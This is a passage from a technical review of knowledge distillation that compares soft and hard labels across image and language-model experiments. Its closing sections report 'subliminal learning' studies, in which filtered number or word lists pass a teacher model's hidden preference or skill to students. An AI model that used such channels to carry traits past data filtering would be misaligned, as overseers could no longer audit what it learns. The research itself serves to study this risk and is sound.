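Linking the draws makes sampled text less informative without distorting the probabilities it is drawn from. A student that also received those probabilities might therefore lose less than one trained on text alone, although it would still see many similar texts. Diao and colleagues did not test this, because they trained their student language models only on text.

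## Cooperative distillation without the teacher's data

Distillation without the teacher's training data also happens with the owner's cooperation, for example when a developer releases a model's weights but not its data. The student's trainer can then use as many undistorted teacher outputs as they like, often together with the weights, so defences and query limits don't cause any differences between soft and hard labels.

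Soft labels usually do better here too, especially on images that differ most from the teacher's training data. One likely reason, contrary to the noise account, is that a hard label treats the teacher's uncertain guess as certain.

### Labels for low-confidence images

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) used a teacher trained on ImageNet to label photographs from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images, many of which show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A student at least as large as the teacher then trained on both collections, with random changes to its images and layers to make the task harder. Each student became the teacher for the next round. After three rounds, the largest network reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 85.5% when trained on ImageNet alone.

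One of their experiments compared soft and hard labels, using the teacher's top probability to estimate how far out of domain each image was. They divided the JFT images into ten bands by this probability, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and took 1.3 million images from each. They trained each student on one band plus the 1.3 million labelled ImageNet images. Teacher and student were both EfficientNet-B0, a small network that reaches 77.3% accuracy without any JFT images.

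Soft and hard labels both improved the student significantly when the images were high-confidence. With low-confidence images, hard labels could make the student worse, but soft labels did not.

The bands are only a rough measure of domain, because a blurred picture of a familiar object can also get a low top probability. With a larger teacher, hard labels did as well as soft labels or slightly better, and Xie, Luong and colleagues concluded that the better choice may vary by case. The benefit was modest for this small network, which reached only 78.1% even with 130 million JFT images and soft labels.

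### False certainty or noise

A hard label can distort a student's scores by treating an uncertain prediction as certain, as in the earlier example with random pixels. It changes the scores most where the teacher is least sure. If teacher and student both give the top class a probability of 0.08, the soft label leaves the student unchanged, but the hard label raises that class's score with a gradient of 0.92. If both give it 0.95, the hard label's gradient is only 0.05.

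Both explanations assume that the teacher's output is unreliable on images from another domain. In the noise account, rounding removes the unreliable lower-ranked probabilities, whereas in the false-certainty account it exaggerates the teacher's confidence in a top class that is itself doubtful.

A two-class example shows when each effect is larger. Take a group of similar images for which the same class always comes first. Let $m$ be the average probability that the teacher gives this class, $\sigma^2$ the variance of that probability between images, and $r$ the most useful target. The expected squared errors for the class are

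$$\text{soft: } (m-r)^2+\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{hard: } (1-r)^2$$

If $m$ and $r$ are both 0.6, the hard label's error is 0.16. The soft label's error can't exceed 0.04, because the probability has to stay between 0.5 and 1 for the class to remain the most likely, so the soft label is better however noisy it is. If $m$ and $r$ are both 0.9, the soft label's error can still reach 0.04, but the hard label's is only 0.01, so rounding the soft label to a hard one can help.

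Rounding can also help at low confidence if the teacher is right more often than its confidence implies. With $m$ at 0.6 and no noise, the hard label is closer when $r$ is above 0.8. Which of the two accounts holds therefore depends on whether the teacher's low confidence is justified. This may be why hard labels did better with a larger teacher, whose top class was probably right more often.

Label smoothing can help separate the accounts, because it softens the hard label without using the teacher's lower-ranked probabilities. Frank and Davis (2024) tried it with a CIFAR-10 teacher in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*. Their images from another domain were 50,000 abstract patterns drawn by OpenGL shaders, which are small graphics programs.

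| Label | CIFAR-10 images | Shader images |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 95.98% | 94.02% |
| Hard | 96.09% | 91.68% |
| Hard, smoothed | 95.81% | 92.07% |

Soft and hard labels worked about equally well on familiar images, but soft labels led by 2.3 points on the shader images. The noise account predicts the opposite change. Smoothing recovered only 0.4 points of that lead, so general overconfidence doesn't explain most of it either.

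Smoothing is a crude test of the effect of false certainty, however, because it softens every label by the same amount, regardless of how confident the teacher is. A better test would keep the teacher's top probability for each image and divide the remainder evenly among the other classes. If these labels worked as well as the full soft labels, the variation in the teacher's confidence would explain the soft labels' advantage. If they worked no better than smoothing, the useful information would have to be in the teacher's probabilities for the lower-ranked classes.

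### One photograph cut into pieces

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, trained students on crops of a single large photograph, such as a busy city street. They rotated, sheared and recoloured the crops. Each student started from random weights and learned to match the teacher's probabilities. One student, a larger network than its ImageNet teacher, reached 69.0% accuracy compared with the teacher's 69.5%, even though the photograph contained almost none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

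They also tried giving students less of the teacher's output:

| What the student saw | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 93.32% | 68.69% | 69.0% |
| Five highest | 92.98% | 64.72% | Not reported |
| Top class only | 91.89% | 60.75% | 43.8% |

Hard labels lose 1.4 points with ten classes, 7.9 with 100 and 25.2 with 1,000. On CIFAR-100, the five highest probabilities recovered half of the loss. The other half depended on the 95 lowest-ranked classes, which suggests that their probabilities are not mostly noise.

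Some of the ImageNet gap reflects the hard-label student's slower learning. After 50 passes through the data, the soft-label student had 63.1% accuracy and the hard-label student had 30.2%. Over the next 150 passes, the soft-label student gained 5.9 points and the hard-label student gained 13.6, so longer training might have narrowed the gap further.

The students' confidence gives some evidence of how this works. On pieces of the photograph, a student's confidence resembled its teacher's, but on real CIFAR-10 images it varied much more and was sometimes extremely high. Asano and Saeed suggest that the student had learned many separate features of each class, which a real picture activates together. With soft labels, a student can learn something about both cats and trucks from a piece that looks slightly like each, whereas a hard label assigns the piece to only one class.

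The photograph has to contain enough detail for this to work. With pieces of a random-noise image, the CIFAR-10 student still reached 69.3%, but the CIFAR-100 student reached only 19.5%. On ImageNet, accuracy after 30 passes was 0.1%, no better than chance.

### Unrelated images and the limits of matching

Menghani and Ravi (2019), in *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, used whole collections of unrelated images and soft labels at temperature 1:

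| Teacher's task | Student's images | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 99.5% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 79.5% |
| 256 kinds of object | OpenImages | 68.2% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet | OpenImages | 72.0% | 55.6% and 59.5% in two runs |

The digit result resembles the case of a digit classifier given pictures of dogs. When Menghani and Ravi plotted the teacher's internal representation of the clothing pictures, some groups of pictures lay near particular digits, so the teacher's outputs could show which shapes resembled which digits.

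These outputs also depended on the teacher's architecture. A simple fully connected student reached 84.0% on digits with a teacher of its own type, but only 68.6% with a more accurate convolutional teacher. The fully connected student apparently had trouble using part of the convolutional teacher's output on clothing, an effect much like that of different pretraining in *StolenLoRA*. When the student could also train on digits, its accuracy rose to 98.2%. There were no hard-label students, so we don't know whether rounding the outputs to hard labels would have removed the part that didn't transfer.

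Foreign images can also make a student less faithful to its teacher. However, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity on ordinary test images and found that extra data almost closed the gap between student and teacher on an easy task. Their MNIST teacher was trained on only 200 digits and was about 85% accurate. A student with the same architecture agreed with it on more than 99% of test digits after training on MNIST and enough of EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters.

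The main CIFAR-100 teacher averaged five networks, and the student was a single network of the same kind. Adding images of house numbers or random pixels to the CIFAR-100 training images made the student worse on every measure, including fidelity. The best method, mixup, blended pairs of CIFAR-100 images and reached only 86% agreement with the teacher. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher almost as much, which means that much of the agreement came from student and teacher classifying the same images correctly.

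Stanton and colleagues trace the loss of fidelity mainly to training. Label noise can't be the cause, since the teacher's own outputs are the right target. Students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they trained on. A student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on 95% of the student's training images after 50,000 generated images were added, and on about 60% after heavy rotation, flipping and recolouring.

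Limited capacity can't explain the student's imperfect agreement with the teacher, because the two networks have the same architecture and the teacher's weights would give the student perfect agreement. Training reached such a solution only when the student started close to the teacher's final weights. Test agreement was about 77% whether the student started from the teacher's initial random weights or from different random weights.

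Images from another domain make the student's task harder even when their labels are exactly right, because they give the student more outputs to fit. The same is true with hard labels, although these experiments used only soft ones.

Students that agreed more with their teacher weren't always more accurate. When the CIFAR-100 teacher was a single network identical to the student, adding generated images increased agreement but lowered the student's accuracy towards the teacher's. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement and accuracy do rise together when students have little data. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relationship between agreement with the teacher and performance on reasoning tasks.

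### Rebuilding the images instead of changing the labels

*Mosaicking to Distill* (Fang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) introduced MosaicKD, a method that changes the images but keeps the soft labels. Photographs of different things often share small details, such as similar fur on several animals. MosaicKD trains an image generator to combine details from photographs in another domain into pictures that the teacher classifies confidently.

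Let $G(z)$ be the picture that the generator makes from random numbers $z$, and let $T$ and $S$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities. The training objective is

$$\min_S\max_G\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(T(G(z))\,\|\,S(G(z)))\big]-\lambda\Big(J+\mathbb{E}_z\big[H(T(G(z)))\big]\Big)$$

The first term trains the generator to produce pictures on which teacher and student disagree, while the student is trained to match the teacher. $J$, which a second network estimates, measures how much small patches of the generated pictures differ from patches of the foreign photographs. Because that network receives only patches, the generator can arrange them into new objects. $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which is low when the teacher puts most of its probability on one class, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the last two terms.

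The main test used CIFAR-100 teachers. These are average accuracies over five teacher-student pairs:

| Foreign images | Ordinary soft-label distillation | Same, with balanced classes | MosaicKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.74% | 59.40% | 69.55% |
| ImageNet, low-confidence images | 43.30% | 37.12% | 67.60% |
| Places365 scenes, low-confidence images | 38.15% | 28.08% | 66.23% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 26.63% | 22.58% | 41.38% |

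Ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100 itself reached 72.27% accuracy. Rebuilding the ImageNet photographs therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to the change of domain. Images of house numbers helped much less, probably because they contain few of the details found in animals, plants and vehicles.

The best patch size depended on the foreign images. For one teacher-student pair, patches 8 or 18 pixels wide worked best with CIFAR-10, giving about 61% accuracy, while whole 32-pixel images gave 51%. With images of house numbers, 4-pixel patches worked best, giving 32% accuracy. Larger patches preserve more of the foreign object, which helps only if the teacher's classes include something similar.

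The choice between soft and hard labels matters less in MosaicKD because the method favours pictures on which the teacher is confident, and for those the two kinds of label are nearly the same. Fang and colleagues didn't train students on hard labels to check this.

Their method also requires gradients through the teacher's weights, so the teacher's owner can use it but an outsider usually can't. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) generates images without any original data and estimates gradients from the teacher's outputs alone.

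### What makes a good set of images

Frank and Davis argue that the images don't have to be familiar, or even real, if they draw enough different responses from the teacher. For each set, they counted how often the teacher ranked each class first. If class $k$ comes first for a share $f_k$ of the images, the evenness of the set is

$$\frac{-\sum_k f_k\log f_k}{\log K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. A value of 1 means that every class comes first equally often. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 teacher:

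| Student's images | Evenness | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 95.98% |
| Shader images | 0.939 | 94.02% |
| Random coloured shapes | 0.801 | 92.08% |
| Food photographs | 0.711 | 93.24% |
| Aircraft photographs | 0.116 | 11.39% |

A set spread evenly over only 1.3 of the ten classes would have an evenness of 0.116. The aircraft student learned almost nothing about the other classes. Evenness isn't the only factor, however. Food photographs, which contain more varied textures and objects, worked better than the coloured shapes despite their lower evenness.

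In the same comparison with a digit classifier as the teacher, a student trained on the teacher's outputs for CIFAR-10 photographs classified 38.8% of MNIST digits correctly, while one trained on its outputs for shader images classified 92.9% correctly. The teacher assigned the photographs to only some of its ten classes, but it assigned shader images to all ten. When a digit classifier is given photographs, missing classes may therefore harm the student more than noisy probabilities do.

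Variety can come from altering the images as well as from choosing them. Without mixup or other changes, a CIFAR-10 student trained on the shader images reached only 31.8% accuracy. Strong alterations and mixup raised this to 94.0%. Frank and Davis also changed the pixels of the aircraft photographs until the images lay just on either side of the teacher's class boundaries, which raised the student's accuracy from 11.4% to 88.1%.

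With a teacher that distinguishes aircraft models, a student trained on shader images reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for one trained on the teacher's own pictures. Shader images also worked less well with stronger teachers. When the teacher was a vision transformer with 98.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the student reached 83.3%, although tripling the training time added more than seven points.

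Other work puts more weight on resemblance to the original data. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) found that transfer sets with equally balanced classes could give very different results, and that sets closer to the training data worked better. *ZOPGA-KD* rejects arbitrary datasets and argues that generated images should closely approximate the original distribution. The shader results contradict this requirement as a general rule, but they don't contradict the claim that resemblance helps. Frank and Davis themselves found that students learned more per example from familiar images.

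The evidence on balancing is also mixed. In a test with 20,000 shader images, a balanced set gave 92.3% accuracy and an unbalanced one 91.4%. But Fang and colleagues found that balancing lowered accuracy for all four foreign sets in their table. They suggest that most images in the rare classes were outliers that the teacher had misclassified, so repeating them made the student overfit. Balancing probably helps when it adds new examples of a neglected class, but it can hurt when it repeats a few misclassified ones.

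Selection matters more when the trainer can keep only a few images. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) compared selected training images with random ones for a small VGG student. The student scored 0.2 points higher with selected images when 10% of the images were dropped, and 5.9 points higher when 90% were dropped.

Generated images also allow comparisons between labels. *CaO$_2$* (2025) compared two standard procedures, one with hard labels and one with soft labels, on the same generated pictures from two ten-class subsets of ImageNet:

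| Images per class | Dog breeds, hard | Dog breeds, soft | Easier objects, hard | Easier objects, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% | 18.2% | 31.8% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 36.2% | 40.1% | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| 50 | 57.6% | 67.0% | 74.2% | 83.9% |

Hard labels did better than soft labels with one image per class, but worse with more. The hard labels were probably the classes used to prompt the generator, so they may have contained information that the teacher lacked. That would help explain an extreme case in the same paper, where a student trained on soft labels from a ResNet-18 reached 1.0% accuracy on a task with 100 classes. *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) found that soft labels did at least as well as hard labels at every number of images it tested.

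Whether a teacher's outputs remain reliable outside its training distribution is still an open question. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) argues that earlier work had not addressed it directly because it mostly studied how the student handles a domain change.

### Dropping doubtful images

A trainer can also drop the images on which the teacher has low confidence. Xie, Luong and colleagues did this before their main experiments, reasoning that such images are usually out-of-domain. They kept JFT images for which the teacher's top probability was above 0.3, selected up to 130,000 per class with the highest confidence, and duplicated images in the smaller classes. The resulting set had 81 million distinct images.

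The test with ten confidence bands supports the filter, since high-confidence images helped with either kind of label. But none of the paper's eight follow-up studies removed the filter. One removed the balancing step, and without it the two smallest of the four networks tested lost 0.3 points each, while the largest did equally well.

Filtering also makes the choice between soft and hard labels less important. If the top probability is at least 0.9, the squared distance between the two can't exceed 0.02. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) filters out examples whose labels are too diffuse but keeps soft labels for the rest, because an example near a class boundary could get the wrong hard label.

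Confidence is an imperfect guide to how useful an image is for training the student. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have kept many of the noise images that Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier labelled with 91% average confidence. It might also discard pieces of a photograph that get only modest probabilities but together help the student learn a great deal, as in the single-photograph experiments.

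### Mixing soft and hard labels

The average of the two labels can have a lower error than either one. In the earlier three-class example, the most useful target was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The noisy soft label (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) had a squared error of 0.155, and the hard label had an error of 0.14. Their average is (0.725, 0.075, 0.20), with an error of 0.026, because the soft label gives class 1 too little probability and the hard label gives it too much.

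Averaging increases the error when the top class is wrong, from 0.26 to about 0.70 for the soft label (0.40, 0.10, 0.50). A trainer could therefore give the hard label more weight on images where the top class has a high probability and less where it has a low one.

Theory offers some support for moving soft labels towards hard ones. In the self-distillation model of Takanami and colleagues, the best labels for the student were consistently more extreme than the teacher's probabilities. However, their model is linear and its teacher and student share a domain, and none of the experiments above averages a teacher's soft and hard labels on images from another domain.

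The evidence is better for combining images from another domain with some correctly labelled ones. In the Noisy Student experiments, an EfficientNet-B0 trained only on JFT images reached 72.6% on ImageNet, compared with 77.3% for one trained only on ImageNet. Training on JFT first and ImageNet afterwards gave 77.5%, and training on both together gave 77.9%. In Menghani and Ravi's experiments, adding only ten in-domain images per class raised the student's accuracy on the 256 kinds of object from 64.0% to 71.6%, above its teacher's 68.2%.

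True labels are less useful when the aim is to copy the teacher. Stanton and colleagues found that adding them to the soft-label loss tended to lower the student's fidelity to the teacher, since a true label differs from the teacher's prediction wherever the teacher is wrong.

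## Language models: sampled text and token probabilities

A language model is a classifier that runs once for every token it generates. Its input is all the text so far, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Pythia, a family of small open models, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The soft label is the teacher's probability for each possible next token, and the hard label is the token the teacher generates. Unlike an image classifier's top class, that token is usually drawn at random, so the same text can continue in different ways.

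### Ten draws from a 70/30 choice

Suppose a teacher gives "big" a 70% chance of being the next word and "large" a 30% chance. If the word is sampled ten times, the teacher writes "big" seven times and "large" three times on average. If the teacher always picked the most likely word, it would write "big" every time, and the text would never reveal the 30% chance of "large".

Ten draws still give only a rough estimate of the probabilities. They split exactly seven to three 27% of the time, and "large" comes up more often than "big" about 5% of the time. With 1,000 draws, the share of "big" has a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points.

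Training on sampled tokens therefore has the right target on average. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, point out that its expected loss differs from the soft-label KL loss only by a constant that depends on the teacher. But a student rarely sees the same long text twice, so for most positions it gets only one sampled token and has to average over similar positions.

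On familiar text, sampled tokens are thus normally a noisier target than token probabilities. Menon and colleagues' variance argument didn't explain why soft labels should beat a classifier's top class, but it applies fully here. It stops applying if the teacher generates text at a temperature of zero, because every token is then the most probable one.

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, compared random draws with top classes directly. Their aim was to save storage, since keeping every probability for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Llama 3. At each position they kept either the teacher's most likely tokens with their probabilities, or tokens drawn at random many times over. The teacher had 3 billion parameters and the students 300 million:

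| Target at each position | Tokens kept | Student's loss on text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| True next token, no teacher | 1 | 2.81 |
| Teacher's most likely tokens | 12 | 2.87 |
| Teacher's most likely tokens | 300 | 2.76 |
| Random draws from the teacher | 2.4 on average | 2.77 |
| Random draws from the teacher | 12.1 on average | 2.75 |
| All probabilities | All | 2.75 |

Twelve randomly drawn tokens worked as well as the full soft label, while the twelve most likely tokens worked worse than having no teacher. This happened even though, at any single position, the most likely tokens approximate the full probabilities as closely as that number of tokens can.

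Keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens fails because it introduces the same error every time. If $P_K$ is the total probability of the kept tokens, the gradient for a kept token's score is $P_K q_i - p_i$, where $q_i$ is the student's probability and $p_i$ the teacher's. This gradient is zero when $q_i = p_i/P_K$. If the kept tokens hold 80% of the probability, the student learns a probability of 0.5 for a token that the teacher gave 0.4, and learns to give the dropped tokens zero probability. The errors from random sampling vary from draw to draw, so they average out.

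Anshumann and colleagues also tried giving the probability missing from the shortened soft label to the true next token. When the soft label kept only the top five tokens, this lowered the loss from 2.96 to 2.78. The true label supplied some of the information about rare words that the shortened soft label lacked.

### Sampled tokens against soft labels on the teacher's text

The theory predicts that soft labels should do at least as well as sampled tokens on text the teacher wrote. Wang and colleagues tested this with several pairs of models. The figures are average scores on tests of general reasoning, mathematics or programming:

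| Teacher and student | Tests | Sampled tokens | Soft labels | Their mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B to 1B | Reasoning | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | Reasoning | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B to 1.5B | Mathematics | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | Programming | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |

Soft labels scored higher in three pairs, and sampled tokens scored higher in one, by 0.6 points. The large Llama gap partly reflects a very weak student. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the Llama student trained on sampled tokens scored 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The soft-label student scored 33.1%.

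The mixture scored highest for every pair. Its hard-label loss includes an extra term, but a plain weighted sum of the two losses also beat either label type alone for the Llama and Qwen2.5 pairs, with scores of 24.2 and 53.6.

Wang and colleagues trace the benefit to exposure bias. A student learns from text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, where one odd choice can lead to text unlike any it saw in training. Adding sampled tokens made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text but more closely on the student's own. They argue that at some positions, such as a plus or minus sign in a calculation, only one token is safe. Students trained on sampled tokens had sharper probabilities, so they chose unsafe tokens less often at these positions.

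Sampled tokens match soft labels on average, so this sharpening would disappear with unlimited data. It probably occurs because the student sees only one sampled token per position and can learn to predict it with near certainty, even when the teacher was undecided. If so, sampling noise itself helps somewhat, but it hurts where several continuations are equally acceptable.

### When the student writes the text

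Another way to reduce exposure bias is to let the student write the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt $x$, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in the answer. The student then reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the student, $p$ is the teacher, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student has written before position $t$.

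The student's text may be unlike anything the teacher writes, so the teacher may be labelling inputs from another domain. But while a digit classifier trained on pictures of dogs won't need to classify dogs in use, a language model will have to continue its own text. Training the student on that text therefore makes sense if the teacher's probabilities are still reliable on it.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, measured how unlikely a student's text can be under its teacher. The teacher was Gemma-7B, fine-tuned to translate Assamese into English, and the student was the smaller Gemma-2B. The teacher's perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical probability it gives to each token, was 1.57 on reference translations and 46.8 on the student's translations. These correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 2%.

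They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for different texts. In their own method, the student proposes each token and the teacher replaces it if it isn't among the teacher's 25 most likely. The translation score is COMET, an automatic measure of quality, and the mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K:

| Text with soft labels | Translation | Mathematics | Translation, student fine-tuned first | Mathematics, student fine-tuned first |
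|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 73.3 | 22.5 | 73.5 | 22.0 |
| Student's own answers | 36.1 | 25.3 | 74.6 | 28.8 |
| Student's answers with replacements | 75.3 | 29.1 | 75.0 | 29.2 |

Without fine-tuning, the student fell below its starting score of 44.5 when it trained on its own translations. Fine-tuning it on reference translations first prevented this drop. It also reduced the share of tokens that the teacher replaced at the start, from 40.9% to 4.7%.

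This is weaker evidence about the labels than it seems. High perplexity means that the teacher assigned low probability to the student's text, but the teacher could still have given good labels for what should come next. Some of the student's translations also repeated one phrase dozens of times, and a student can learn little from such text even with perfect labels. In mathematics, the student's own answers worked better from the start than reference answers did.

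### Can the teacher finish the student's answer?

A more direct test is to stop the student partway through a problem and let the teacher finish. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, did this on five sets of competition problems. They also trained an adapted version of each teacher by rewarding it for reaching the right answer from a student's unfinished one. The table shows how often each teacher's final answer was correct:

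| Share of the student's answer supplied | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, adapted | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

Unfamiliar text may not fully explain the large drop for the original Qwen teacher. Zhang and colleagues did not test the teacher continuing from half of its own answer, so their results don't separate the effect of the student's style from the effects of length or of mistakes already made. A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee good probabilities at each token.

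The adapted teachers give better evidence that the labels matter. The adapted Qwen teacher solved fewer problems from scratch than the original, yet its student averaged 35.3%, compared with 31.5% for the original teacher's student. With the DeepSeek teachers, adaptation raised the student's average from 30.2% to 33.2%. A teacher's ability to solve problems is partly separate from its ability to give useful labels on a student's attempts. The original Qwen teacher's labels were still useful, as they raised its student's average from 12.5% to 31.5%.

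These labels become less reliable later in the answer. In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3-4B teacher finish answers begun by a Qwen3-1.7B student on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The teacher solved 85.8% of the problems alone, and its accuracy fell steadily as the student's part grew. The student solved 73.8% alone and did better when given more of the teacher's answer. Zu and colleagues also found that training on only the first part of each student answer worked better than training on all of it.

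Student mistakes seem to explain much of the decline. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates correct student answers from wrong ones, and finds that the teacher's ability to finish an answer drops markedly as a wrong one goes on. It therefore trains on all of a correct answer but only the opening of a wrong one.

### Would the teacher's top token be safer?

According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), after a mistake the teacher's probabilities are split between continuations that carry on from the error, as such a text normally would, and continuations that correct it.

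Suppose the teacher gives 55% to a token that continues the text and 45% to one that begins a correction, and the student should learn the correction. Rounding to the top token gives the correction zero probability, for a squared error of 2, compared with 0.605 for the soft label. If the teacher instead gave 45% to continuing and 55% to the correction, the top token would be exactly right, and the soft label's error would be 0.405. As with images, rounding helps only when the right answer already has the highest probability. A token sampled from the teacher's probabilities would begin the correction 45% of the time in the first example and 55% in the second.

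Rounding can't help with repetition loops. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows a student repeating itself while the teacher gives high probability to each repeated token. The teacher's predictions are accurate, because a looping text usually goes on looping, but they are a poor target for a student that ought to stop.

Fu and colleagues also compared two ways of using the teacher's probabilities on student-written text. Many on-policy methods use only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote at each position. A Qwen2.5-7B student trained this way averaged 36.4% on five mathematics tests. It averaged 41.7% when trained to match the teacher's probabilities over a set of the teacher's most likely tokens.

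Most of that difference arose because the two models split some special markers into different pieces, so the teacher gave low probability to harmless tokens. When Fu and colleagues excluded problematic markers from both methods, the scores were 40.7% and 41.5%.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), in which a model acts as its own teacher, reports a somewhat larger gain. Qwen3-4B scored 84.1 and 60.0 on two tests when trained with probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and 82.1 and 57.3 when trained with only the sampled token's probability.

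In both experiments, using more of the soft label worked better on text foreign to the teacher. But neither fully compares soft with hard labels, because the smaller target in each is part of the soft label rather than a token chosen by the teacher. Wang and colleagues come closer to that comparison, reporting that adding hard labels to soft ones also improved on-policy distillation in both reasoning and programming. Hard labels can therefore help on student-written text, at least when combined with soft labels.

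### A preference hidden in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained student models on text with no visible connection to what the students learned. They gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to remove any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on what remained. The copy became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

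The student was trained only on sampled tokens, so hard labels were enough to transfer the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among the models that showed this effect in the original work. The preference did not transfer between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues also ran the MNIST experiment with noise images that Li and colleagues later analysed. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated it 100 times. Each student had the teacher's starting weights and copied only three extra outputs on 60,000 images of noise. The students then classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, with single runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

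The existing theory covered one training step, and Kitkana and Arora checked whether it holds over many. At each step they compared the direction that improves the match on noise with the direction that improves digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. But the cosine was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects on digit recognition accumulated.

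They then removed the part of each step that also helped with digits. The students matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well as before, but their accuracy on digits was 10.1%, no better than chance. Two students can therefore copy a teacher equally well on inputs from another domain and differ by 45 points on the teacher's own task, so low loss on proxy data is weak evidence that a student has learned that task.

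### Why the starting weights matter

A student trained on a teacher's numbers can pick up the teacher's preference for owls if that preference happens to affect which numbers the teacher chooses. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that most such links are meaningless accidents of the weights. A student with the same weights has the same links, so learning to write the teacher's numbers also strengthens its preference for owls. In a student with different weights, the same numbers may be linked to something else or to nothing.

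To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened any meaningful links, but the change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. They take this as strong evidence that accidental structure plays a key role, but not proof that nothing else does.

Shared starting weights turn out not to be strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia that differ in their random starting weights, in the order of their training data, or in both. The students trained on numbers that the teachers had written. Tang and colleagues counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did:

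| Pythia teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred even after each change, including a change of architecture, but it was far stronger when the teacher and student were the same model. The role of the starting weights alone is less clear. In OLMo, another open model family, students that shared only their starting weights with the teacher gained a median of 2.1 points, and those that shared only the training text gained 3.4.

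Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights, which suggests that the effect is not limited to LoRA.

These results fit the pattern in *StolenLoRA* and in some of the BERT experiments, where students did better when they shared the teacher's pretrained model.

### What soft labels add to the transfer

If soft labels contain more of a teacher's accidental structure than sampled tokens do, they should pass on more of it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with a skill that no model could have had beforehand. They generated a small neural network with random weights and trained a teacher, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to predict the network's outputs. The teacher then wrote 250,000 lists of words and 10,000 answers to everyday requests. The researchers removed digits and task-related words from both the text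 and the teacher's probabilities.

They scored each student by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that its predictions explain:

| Model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student, probabilities of the 32 most likely tokens | 0.38 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the real data | 0.27 |
| Student, sampled tokens | 0.00 |

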